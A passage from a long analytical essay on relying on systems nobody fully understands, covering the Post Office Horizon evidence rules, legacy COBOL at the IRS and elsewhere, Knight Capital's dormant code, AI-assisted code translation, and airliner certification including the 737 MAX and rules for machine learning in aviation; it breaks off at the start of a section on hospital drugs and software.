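Two days later, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer was working (*1 May 2026 minutes*, 2026). Chakrabarti's amendment would not have required this, since it allowed unchallenged evidence to be admitted. The committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate.

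The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the draft as encouraging compliance with existing conditions in sections 117 and 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Section 117 covers business records and lets a court exclude any of doubtful reliability. Section 129 applies when a machine's output depends on information that a person supplied, and requires proof that the information was accurate. It addresses incorrect input, the kind of error that worried the Law Commission in 1997. But at Dalmellington the pouch did contain £8,000, and the software caused the error when the clerk pressed Enter again. Section 129 also expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device has been properly set.

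The next set of amendments did not include even these changes. The committee signed *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* in June, and most of them took effect on 5 October. They do not change the parts of the rules on expert evidence and hearsay, where the draft would have gone. The presumption that helped to convict the sub-postmasters also remains in force.

The inquiry has been slow as well. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026), a post on a journalist's blog, reported in June that the remaining volumes would not appear before September, because Williams was still giving people he planned to criticise a chance to respond. As of early December 2026, only Volume 1 appears to have been published. The police, who are waiting for the final report before recommending charges, said on 30 November that their investigation was focused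 on 15 suspects.

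## Old software that still runs governments and banks

Fujitsu's engineers could explain many of Horizon's faults, but banks and governments also depend on programs whose authors retired decades ago, and very few people are left who can explain some of them. Much of this software is in COBOL, a programming language for business records that dates from around 1960. Increment's *It's COBOL all the way down* (2018) cites figures from earlier in the decade, when the Bank of New York Mellon reported 343 million lines of COBOL in active use and the US Social Security Administration reported about 60 million.

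Institutions lose their understanding of a program gradually. Its builders retire or change jobs, and because the program still works, managers see little reason to pay new people to spend years learning it. The remaining knowledge may end up with one person. The magazine Logic interviewed the sole maintainer of a system that tracks American veterans' appeals against benefit decisions. The board that uses the system had decided about 90,000 appeals in the previous year.

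### Naur's theory of programs

The usual precaution is to write documentation. In *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued that documentation is not enough, because the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads. Naur called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

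A programmer who has the theory of a program knows which part of the world each piece of code deals with and why it was written that way. The programmer can also see how a new requirement resembles something the program already does, and therefore where to make the change. For example, a tax program might skip a penalty for certain farmers. Anyone who can read the code can see the exception, but they may not be able to tell whether Congress required it, a court ordered it, or a programmer added it to work around a fault in a machine that no longer exists, and nobody can safely remove it without knowing which.

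Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions. One group had written it and another wanted to extend it. The second group had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and the first group's advice. Even so, in several major cases it proposed patches that would have wrecked the design, and the first group saw at once that the existing structure could already handle the extensions. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's advice. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

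In Naur's view, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results for years, and people notice the death only when they ask for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur thought reviving a program from its documentation alone was "strictly impossible", and he advised institutions to discard a dead program and let a new team solve the problem afresh.

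Naur's claim that reviving a program is impossible goes too far. He offered only two cases, a compiler and an industrial monitoring system. He complained that nobody had tested programming methods in controlled experiments, but he did not propose an experiment to test his own view. He thought revival was impossible because nobody can write down rules for recognising which situations are alike. Even if that is true, a new team can still read the code, run it, and develop its own theory of the program, much as engineers learn about a machine whose designers are dead. Naur partly conceded this when he called revival "at best costly" and warned that the new theory might differ from the old one.

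In *Holding A Theory*, the blogger codepoetics expected Naur to say that a program's structure carries its programmers' theory, and was disappointed that he treats the program as a kind of residue. The compiler partly supports the blogger, since its design was still recognisable after ten years of bad patches. A weaker version of Naur's claim seems right. Code preserves what a program does much better than why it does it, and recovering the reasons takes a lot of work.

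### The Individual Master File

The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has found it very hard to replace its Individual Master File, although Naur expected that starting again would cost no more than reviving an old program. The file, the authoritative record of individuals' tax accounts, dates from the 1960s. Programmers wrote it in COBOL and in assembly language, which spells out a processor's individual instructions. Virtually every other IRS system depends on the file's output, directly or indirectly. The IRS processes more than 150 million returns a year from individuals and businesses.

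The IRS began its current attempt to replace the system in 2009, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It planned to replace selected functions by 2014, then moved that date to 2023. By 2021 it was aiming to replace the whole system by 2030. It then suspended two essential projects and moved their staff to work it considered more urgent, which left the full replacement without a target date, according to GAO's *IRS Needs to Complete Modernization Plans and Fully Address Cloud Computing Requirements*. By September 2024 the target was 2028, and the IRS had spent $2 billion, according to GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025).

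Congress could easily have missed how badly this was going. In the 2024 fiscal year the IRS delivered 181 of its 190 modernisation projects within 15 days of the planned date, but it measured progress against its latest plans. GAO's *IRS Needs to Complete Planning and Improve Reporting for Its Modernization Programs* (2024) notes that the IRS left earlier goals out of its quarterly reports to Congress, so the nine-year delay did not appear there.

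By May 2024 the IRS had converted Master File code into Java, a newer and much more widely known language, and was testing the result, according to Nextgov/FCW's *IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says* (2024). John Koskinen, a former commissioner, compared the job to fixing a plane in flight, because the agency must also prepare each year for the next tax season and any changes Congress has made. The IRS then postponed the switch to the new code until after the 2025 filing season. A watchdog's report estimated that the delay could cost up to $70 million, according to Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024).

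In March 2025, before that filing season ended, the IRS paused all 23 of its modernisation programmes to reconsider its priorities. By June it had drafted nine initiatives to pursue instead. A year later it was still developing the new plan, and GAO was waiting for details.

Many of the people who knew the IRS's old systems left. According to GAO's *2025 Tax Filing* (2026), 17,047 employees, about 17 percent of the workforce, took deferred resignation or early retirement in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *GAO Finds IRS Could Improve Staffing, ERC Administration* reported that the agency could not easily replace senior IT staff, so junior staff took over their tasks. In December 2025, an internal IRS report warned that critical systems would not be ready for the start of the 2026 filing season.

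The tax system kept working. FedScoop reported that the IRS handled paper returns more slowly than its own target in 2026, but over the fiscal year the agency collected about $5.6 trillion and paid out about $670 billion. GAO's *IRS's FY 2026 and FY 2025 Financial Statements*, published in November 2026, found the statements reliable, but also found that the IRS still had to use substantial workarounds to produce them because of limitations in the systems that track unpaid taxes.

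### What decades of use can prove

A long record without errors is evidence that a program is reliable. A program with error rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of handling n independent cases without an error. That chance is 5 percent when p is about 3/n. After 150 million tax returns without an error, one could therefore be 95 percent confident that the program gets fewer than one return in 50 million wrong.

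That calculation assumes somebody would have noticed an error. This is often true for taxes, because people work out what they owe before the IRS does, and they complain if it asks for more. They are less likely to report a mistake in their favour. The Post Office also had years of experience with Horizon, but learned little because it treated complaints as signs of theft.

The calculation also holds only if next year's returns resemble last year's. In July 2025 Congress created new deductions for tips and overtime pay, which the IRS had to support in the 2026 filing season. Sixty years of successful processing are very weak evidence that code nobody has used before will work. That record also depended on people who caught errors and adapted the program each year, so it becomes weaker evidence once they leave.

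Fear of switching systems can still be reasonable. The benefits of a new system arrive over many years, while one failed filing season could delay refunds to millions of households. The $70 million that the IRS risked by waiting is about 0.01 percent of what it pays out in a year. Running the old and new systems on the same returns and comparing the results would reduce the danger, but it costs money and requires people who can tell which result is correct when the results differ.

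An agency can make the same argument for postponing the switch every year. Each postponement may be sensible on its own, but each time, fewer people at the agency understand the old system, so the switch gets riskier. An agency afraid of changing a program has a strong reason to keep paying the people who know it.

### New Jersey's unemployment claims

In April 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, asked for volunteers who knew COBOL. The language helped run the state's unemployment insurance system, according to WHYY's *Why N.J. wants coders fluent in a 60-year-old language*. Edenfield's *What New Jersey's COBOL Disaster Teaches Us* (2020) reported that 362,000 people had applied in two weeks and blamed the system's outages on the old mainframe software. Hackaday's *COBOL Isn't the Issue* (2020) reported that other states made similar appeals and that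 IBM offered free COBOL training.

The historian Mar Hicks gave a different account in *Built to Last* (2020). Hicks found that the COBOL programs that processed claims had kept working, and that the failures were in the Java-based website where people applied. Hicks blamed years of cuts to the staff who maintained these systems, and argued that COBOL was a convenient scapegoat. William Malik, a software industry veteran, also defended COBOL in *Governing*, but thought the likely cause was too little processing power or memory. Hicks's account of which component failed deserves more weight, because Malik was guessing from outside.

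The old systems may be partly at fault even if the COBOL language is not. In March 2020 Congress extended unemployment benefits to self-employed people and added $600 a week to payments, so states had to change their software quickly. Naur would expect states without programmers who understood that software to struggle. In *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (2024), the economist Michael Navarrete found that claimants waited longer in states with COBOL benefit systems, and that card spending there fell by 2.8 percentage points relative to other states. But a state that never replaced its COBOL may also have neglected its website and dismissed its programmers. Navarrete's result is therefore compatible with Hicks's explanation, and a state that had rewritten everything in Java and then dismissed its programmers might have done just as badly.

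### Knight Capital's dormant code

Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, had plenty of programmers but still lost more than $460 million because of code it had stopped using nine years earlier. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the loss happened.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old feature, Power Peg, relied on a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was filled.

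In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, or setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check.

On the morning of 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which sent orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold short another $3.15 billion. When its staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

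Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because staff did not normally read messages of that type. Knight had also received a warning the previous October, when one trading desk accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without checking whether similar errors could occur in its other systems.

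Knight could have prevented most of the loss without anyone understanding Power Peg, but it had no automatic check comparing the orders leaving the router with those coming in. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. Staff could watch the positions grow on a screen, but it didn't show the limits. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks.

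Knight's losses give the IRS good reason to be nervous about switching systems. They also suggest that leaving old code alone is not necessarily safe, since Power Peg became dangerous while nobody was using it.

### Using AI to explain and translate old code

Language models have made it much easier to find out what old code does. In *Leveraging LLMs for Legacy Code Modernization* (2024), Colin Diggs and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, had models write line-by-line comments for a medical records system and for programs in IBM mainframe assembly language. Human reviewers judged the comments mostly accurate, complete and useful, though assembly language was harder for the models. No automatic measure reliably predicted which comments were good, so the reviewers still had to understand the code.

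Banks now do this on a large scale. Morgan Stanley built a tool that turns old code into plain-English descriptions, which its developers use when they rewrite the programs. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that the tool had processed nine million lines since January and saved 280,000 hours of work. That is about two minutes a line, which is plausible for code that is hard to read. But the hours saved don't measure how often a description missed the reason for a rule. In February 2026 Anthropic began promoting its coding agent, Claude Code, for mapping how the parts of a COBOL system depend on one another.

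The most striking results come from video games. Hobbyists have long tried to reconstruct games' source code from the finished programs, which could take a team of volunteers years. By October 2026 they were using AI for much of this work, 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026). TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that games suit AI agents because a computer can check each attempt against the original. Hobbyists commonly compile the reconstructed code and compare the result with the original program byte by byte. An exact match proves that the two programs behave identically, even in parts no player has reached.

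These projects are strong evidence that a program can be recovered after its authors leave. But a match doesn't recover the authors' reasons, and AI can produce one without any person learning how the game works. When volunteers did the reconstruction by hand, they ended up with both the code and a group of people who knew the program. The hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work.

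Agencies and banks face a harder problem, because a translation from COBOL to Java won't match the original byte by byte. They have to compare what the two programs do with the same inputs, and tests built from past transactions can miss code that has sat unused for years, as Power Peg had. A faithful translation also keeps every unexplained exception. More programmers can read the result, which helps with the shortage of COBOL skills, but they still don't know why the farmers are excused the penalty. If nobody studies the program during the translation, the institution gets new code that nobody understands, as can happen when AI writes a program from scratch.

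An AI system might hold the theory of a program. Naur reserved theories for people because no set of rules can capture which situations are relevantly alike. Language models don't work from such rules either, so his argument does not exclude them. A model that could explain the Master File, justify its parts and identify where a change belongs would meet much of Ryle's test. It could also keep teaching new employees after the experienced ones retire. It would be weakest at justification, because if nobody wrote down the reason for an exception, the model could only guess, and readers could not tell from the text that it was guessing.

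The best time to use these tools is therefore while some of the old programmers are still around to correct them. The IRS is losing that chance. Accounting Today's *IRS AI projects fall by the wayside due to staff cuts* reports that the agency's workforce has shrunk by more than a quarter, with IT staff hit particularly hard. An institution that has translated a system at least has a simple way to test its own understanding. It can give its programmers a change they haven't seen before, ask them to predict everything the change will affect, and then run the program to check.

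## Certifying airliners

The US tax agency trusts its old software after using it for sixty years. A new airliner has no such record when it first carries passengers, so a regulator has to decide beforehand whether it is safe enough. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart, EASA, expect any failure that could destroy the aircraft to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. No test can show that a new design meets this standard, but the airliners in service mostly seem to meet it.

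### Three billion hours

The calculation for error-free tax returns works for flight hours too. If failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of flying T hours without one is e^(−λT). To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a billion, testers need:

T = ln(20) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours

The test would take one aircraft, flying day and night, about 340,000 years. It would take a thousand aircraft 340 years, and a single failure would make the test longer.

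The standard isn't excessive. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just meets the standard has about a 10 percent chance of failing catastrophically on at least one aircraft. If each aircraft had 100 such systems, the fleet would have about ten catastrophic failures on average.

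Aircraft makers use redundancy to try to reach failure rates too low to measure in tests. If two parts can do the same job, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a flight, and they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in 100 million. Testers can measure the first number and calculate the second. But parts often don't fail independently. Birds fly in flocks, so an aircraft that hits one with its left engine may well hit another with its right.

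Software makes this worse because it doesn't wear out. It fails on combinations of inputs that its designers handled incorrectly, and a second copy of the program will fail on the same ones. Having separate teams write their own versions helps less than one would hope, because the teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Engineers also can't add a safety margin by making a program stronger, as they can with a wing spar.

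Finding and fixing faults doesn't get a program to one in a billion either. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, Butler and Finelli assumed that the failure rates of six programs would keep falling as they had when programmers removed earlier faults. Their target was ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. Finding the last fault that had to be removed to meet it would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program.

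Littlewood and Strigini argue that someone who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000. Anyone who believes, after a test of ordinary length, that the program will run for a billion hours without failing must have more or less believed it before the test.

Regulators dealt with this by formally excluding software faults from the billion-hour figure. The industry's software guidelines stated that nobody could estimate the chance of such faults with enough confidence, and called instead for good practice in writing, testing and documenting the code. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini complained that people were now citing their argument to defend this arrangement. They had meant it as a reason to admit how little anyone knew about a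 system before it entered service, and sometimes to keep it out of service.

### What Downer thinks the tests leave out

John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, has the best-known explanation of why airliners are so reliable anyway. *Rational Accidents* (Downer, 2024) argues that near-perfect reliability ought to be impossible to achieve or to predict from tests and models, because no test reproduces the world exactly. The differences rarely matter for a failure rate of one in a hundred hours, but for a rate of one in a billion, something nobody thought to test can make the calculation wrong.

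The FAA's bird test shows how much judgement goes into even a simple procedure. Testers run an engine at full power and fire birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. The birds travel at 200 knots. Critics wanted 250, since aircraft are allowed to fly that fast at low altitude, but the FAA replied that a faster bird can strain the fan blades less. The pilots' union doubted that. People also argue about what kind of bird to use and how many.

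Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, says that regulators get their confidence from how earlier aircraft performed rather than from such tests. They satisfy themselves that the changes won't make things worse, and assume that the new aircraft will be about as reliable as the old ones. This works because manufacturers change very little at a time. They waited until air forces had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before putting either in an airliner, although both save fuel.

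The industry also studies its accidents with unusual care. Two de Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954 after cracks that pressure tests had failed to reveal formed at the corners of their square windows. Airliner windows have been rounded ever since. Such lessons stay useful only while new aircraft resemble earlier ones, so each part of the method depends on the others. Long service reveals rare faults, investigators explain them, and a stable design keeps the explanations relevant.

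Downer's counterexample is Concorde, which was new in almost every respect. It made only about 50,000 flights in 27 years, and one of them ended in a fatal crash. The late-2010s average was one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights, according to MIT Sloan's *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (2024). But one crash is weak evidence, because an aircraft with a true risk of one crash per million flights would still have had about a 5 percent chance of crashing at least once in 50,000.

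### Judging the people instead

Someone must still decide whether a change is small and whether a test was good enough. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) found that the FAA mostly left this to the manufacturers. It deputised their engineers, typically people with 15 to 20 years' experience, as "designees" who checked compliance on its behalf while still being paid by the company. The practice dates from the 1920s. The FAA had about three designees for each of its certification employees in 1980, and eleven by 1992. Congress's auditors concluded in 1993 that designees did 90 to 95 percent of the regulatory work.

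Money was one reason the FAA delegated certification work, but more staff would not have solved the problem. In 1989 an internal FAA review found that the agency had delegated practically all the work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management computer because its own people didn't know the system well enough to say what the tests should be. That kind of knowledge comes from building the system. Downer concludes that because the FAA couldn't answer the technical question, it made a social judgment instead, about whether the engineers were competent and honest, and let them judge the aircraft.

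This looks like the conflict of interest that damaged the rating agencies, because the company being examined pays the examiner. The usual defence is that manufacturers want safe aircraft too. After a string of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled options on the McDonnell Douglas DC-10, few bought its successor, and the company eventually merged with Boeing. Plane crashes are widely reported, whereas a bad mortgage security could go unnoticed for years.

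The defence is sound but incomplete. A manufacturer that has staked its future on a new model also has strong reasons to finish on time, since the costs of delay are certain and a crash is only possible. Boeing also met two conditions that Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* identifies as making delegation risky: the agency struggled to monitor the delegated work, and the company had political influence.

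The system also changed after the period Downer studied. A 2005 rule let the FAA authorise a company's whole organisation instead of choosing individuals. Boeing adopted this in 2009, and its managers then appointed and supervised the engineers who acted for the FAA. In October 2018, shortly before the first 737 MAX crash, Congress passed a law that pushed the agency to delegate still more. A former FAA lawyer said the law "mandated regulatory capture", according to a New York Times report quoted in Understanding Society's *Regulatory delegation at the FAA* (2019).

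### How far a good record stretches

Downer's account depends on new aircraft being similar to old ones, and nobody has a measure of similarity. Littlewood and Strigini raised this problem in 1993. They also showed that a run of successes proves little even if every design is of the same kind. Somebody who starts with no opinion and sees n successes in n attempts should put the chance of another at (n + 1)/(n + 2). The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the 737. If the previous eleven had all met the standard, the formula gives 12/13, or about 92 percent, which is far below the confidence regulators claim.

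They were also wary of relying on small improvements. Strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to a part that can't take it. In some large programs, repairs eventually introduce as many faults as they remove. Small changes are reassuring only if engineers understand how the parts affect each other, which an institution can't assume when the artifact is opaque.

Downer's theory also risks being circular. Downer acknowledges that many aviation engineers regard composite airframes as a radical innovation, but counts them as a cautious step because the military used them first. If every change that works out is judged afterward to have been small, the theory can't be proved wrong. Downer still seems right that service experience provides most of the evidence that airliners are reliable, since the arithmetic shows that tests can't provide it. But the theory gives no way to tell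 in advance when a change is big enough that the old record no longer counts.

### MCAS and its single sensor

The FAA approved the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017 by amending the certificate of the older 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Under pressure from Airbus, whose A320neo burned less fuel, Boeing fitted larger engines to the 737 and had to mount them further forward and higher on the wing.

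In that position the engines tended to push the nose up when it was already high, so the control column felt lighter than the rules allow. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which swivelled the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

The first version of MCAS acted only in sharp turns at high speed, when one sensor showed a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and another showed strong acceleration. It could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees. Flight tests in 2016 then showed that the aircraft needed MCAS at low speed too, where there is no strong acceleration to detect. Boeing removed the acceleration condition and let MCAS move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. It could also act repeatedly, five seconds after each time the pilot corrected it.

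MCAS now depended on a single angle-of-attack sensor. The aircraft had two, one on each side of the nose, but the software didn't compare them.

Whether that was acceptable depended on the hazard assessment. Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Engineers may allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours. At that rate, 400 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would have about twelve such failures a year. To keep catastrophes to one in a billion hours, pilots would have to save the aircraft in 9,999 of every 10,000 cases.

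Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted tail movement within seconds and switch off the tail motor, as they had learned to do for other faults. US accident investigators later found that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail, without simulating the broken sensor that would cause the movement. In a real failure, the same sensor would also make the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the crew would have to identify the fault that mattered among several alarms.

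### Who knew what

In 2015 a Boeing engineer deputised to act for the FAA asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In a simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report of the House committee's Democratic majority, found that four deputised engineers knew of this result and found no sign that any of them had told the FAA. In an internal survey in 2016, 39 percent of Boeing's deputised engineers said they had perceived undue pressure.

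The FAA's test pilots knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they hadn't known. Boeing had asked the training staff to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they had agreed. Boeing badly wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed the training.

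So the doubts came from people close to the software, as the certainty trough would predict, while pilots had no opinion of MCAS because nobody had told them it existed. Delegation was not the only problem, however. When the FAA's own specialists objected over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris, their managers overruled them.

### Two crashes, nineteen weeks apart

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX less than three months old crashed twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. Its replacement angle-of-attack sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than twenty times before handing over the controls. Pilots could save an aircraft with this fault, but not reliably. The day before, a different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely, after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped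 them work out what to switch off.

MIT Sloan reports that Boeing first suggested that Lion Air's maintenance and pilots were at fault. On 6 November, Boeing issued a bulletin reminding crews of the procedure for a runaway tail motor, and the FAA made this mandatory the next day. Neither the bulletin nor the FAA's order named MCAS, which Boeing described to airlines only a few days later.

In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or roughly one every three years. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, apparently judging that the risk over a few months was small and that pilots now knew what to do. Airlines kept taking deliveries. Most MAXs also lacked a working alert for when the two sensors disagreed, because of a software error that Boeing had discovered in 2017. A statement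 filed with the Senate Commerce Committee lists not telling the FAA about this error among Boeing's faults.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard (Daniels, 2020, *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*). A sensor had again failed. The crew did switch off the tail motor, but the aircraft was going too fast for them to turn the tail by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

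China, Ethiopia and Singapore banned the MAX the next day. On 12 March, as European regulators grounded it too, the FAA said that its review showed "no systemic performance issues". Learmount notes in *The Max crux* that the FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March. By then two aircraft had crashed, the mechanism was known, and the FAA had its own estimate of 15 crashes. Waiting after the first crash was a debatable mistake, since the estimate depended on how pilots would respond, but there was very little case for waiting after the second.

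### Does the MAX refute Downer?

The MAX appears to be an awkward case for Downer. It was a modest revision of one of the most heavily used airliners in history, from the most experienced manufacturer, yet two MAX aircraft crashed within two years of the model entering service.

Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* attributes these accidents to avoidable design shortcomings rather than to problems nobody could have foreseen, and describes a company where managers with business degrees had displaced the engineers who once set its priorities. The evidence fits this explanation. A simulator session with a failed sensor and all its alarms would probably have exposed the problem without three billion hours of testing. But if we accept the explanation, almost no crash can count against the theory, because it attributes good safety records to the industry's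 habits and bad ones to the decline of those habits.

The 737 MAX case refutes an idea that readers could easily take from Downer, that a small change to a proven aircraft is safe. Boeing had a commercial interest in the MAX counting as a small change, because that kept certification quick and pilot training cheap. The company therefore had to defend the aircraft's similarity to earlier 737s, which was supposed to be a matter of fact. MCAS existed partly to make the MAX handle like its predecessor. Fifty years of 737 flights provided no evidence about software that could repeatedly override the pilot based on data from one sensor.

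The crashes support Downer's account of delegation. The FAA was relying on its judgement of people, as Downer had said, but it had given up much of its say over who those people were and had no dependable way of hearing their concerns. An agency that can't judge an aircraft has to be very good at judging the people who make it, and by 2016 the FAA had let that ability weaken.

### Delegation since 2020

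The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle rises, and can't overpower a pilot pulling on the control column. Pilots train for it in a simulator.

A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the individual engineers who act for it inside a company, and the Act forbids managers to interfere with their work. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can move the flight controls without the pilot's command. The FAA also can't delegate its findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave, a rule that directly addresses the error in the MAX.

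The Act left delegation in place, and it's hard to see what else Congress could have done. *Boeing 737 Max* (Stubblefield, 2026), a University of Michigan case study, still describes the pattern Downer found, in which technology advances faster than regulators' expertise and oversight moves into the industry.

Culture has proved harder to change by law. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew out of a MAX 9 in flight, apparently because workers had not put back its bolts. This time the FAA grounded the affected aircraft within hours. The next month, experts appointed under the Act reported a gap between what Boeing's managers said about safety and what its employees believed, and doubted that the deputised engineers could raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

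In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authority to certify on the agency's behalf for three years from June. On 12 September it proposed fining the company $3.1 million, partly because a Boeing employee had allegedly pressed a deputised engineer to approve a MAX that the engineer thought did not comply, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. The alleged pressure is the kind that the 2020 Act was meant to stop, but this time the FAA found out about it. Two weeks later the agency nevertheless said that Boeing could again issue final airworthiness certificates, which cover single aircraft and not designs, for some new MAXs and 787s, in alternate weeks with FAA inspectors. Alternating is a sensible precaution because the FAA can compare what the two sets of inspectors find.

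### Rules for machine learning

Regulators now have to decide what to do about neural networks, such as those that recognise a runway in a camera image. One of the main checks on ordinary aviation software does not work for them. Under the existing guidelines, developers trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and show that their tests have exercised all of that code. A neural network's code is short and repetitive, and a single test image may run every line of it. The network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers set in training, none of which corresponds to a particular requirement.

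Testing can't provide the missing assurance. If a network gets a million independent test images right, one can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below three in a million. But if it handles ten images a second and any error could be fatal, it would need an error rate of about three in 100 trillion to meet the billion-hour standard.

EASA has gone furthest in writing rules. Its 2024 concept paper sorts applications by how much authority the human keeps: some assist a pilot, some share the work, and some act largely on their own. The paper gives detailed guidance only for the first two kinds. In November 2025 the agency released draft specifications based on that guidance for public comment.

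EASA proposes "learning assurance" in place of tracing code. The applicant defines the conditions in which the network will operate, such as weather, light and types of runway, and shows that the training data cover them. The applicant also keeps separate data for the final tests, and must argue that performance on those data will carry over to real flights. Training must stop before approval, so that the network in the aircraft is the one the applicant tested. EASA accepts that even after these steps nobody may be able to explain the network well enough, and in that case it expects extra protection around the network.

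The FAA published a much less detailed roadmap in 2024. The agency distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use, and addresses learned systems first. It proposes to start where failure would do little harm and apply that experience to harder cases. It also tells people not to talk about AI as if it were a person, because the humans who design and operate it must remain responsible for safety.

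Both agencies are trying to keep most of the old reasons for relying on a system. An outside body still certifies it, mainly by looking at how carefully its makers worked. The FAA's plan to begin with low-risk uses is almost the same as Downer's method, except that there is no existing service record to build on.

The most useful protection is probably an ordinary program, simple enough to certify in the old way, that monitors the network's output and takes over if the aircraft nears a limit. Littlewood and Strigini recommended such independent monitors in 1993. The network then doesn't need to be right a billion times in a row, but the monitor has to detect danger without relying on the same camera. It can do this more easily when the aircraft is flying too low or too steeply than when it is approaching the wrong runway.

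The human check is weaker than the European categories suggest. MCAS in effect relied on the pilot as its backup, and its safety case failed because engineers guessed how quickly a surprised crew would understand it. A network whose errors are rare and hard to predict would give pilots even less practice. EASA asks applicants to show that crews can understand the system and step in. After the MAX, it should require them to show this with ordinary pilots and every alarm sounding.

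Updates will be the hardest thing to fit into the old method. When Boeing revises a wing, engineers can list the parts that changed. Retraining a network on a few thousand extra images may slightly alter every number in it, and its behaviour may change sharply in a few untested situations while staying the same almost everywhere else. Regulators would have to decide whether the old network's service record counts for the retrained one. If it does, they may be trusting a record that no longer applies, as they did with the 737. If it doesn't, each update resets the count of flight hours to zero, and operators will have a reason not to fix the faults they find.

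## Drugs and diagnostic software in hospitals

Doctors can rely on a treatment even if nobody knows how it works, because somebody has measured its effect on patients. A trial with several hundred patients can show that a drug helps one in ten of them, whereas no affordable test can show that an airliner's systems fail less than once in a billion hours. Hospitals have been slower to ask for evidence of how software affects patients.

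### Lithium and the 1962 drug law

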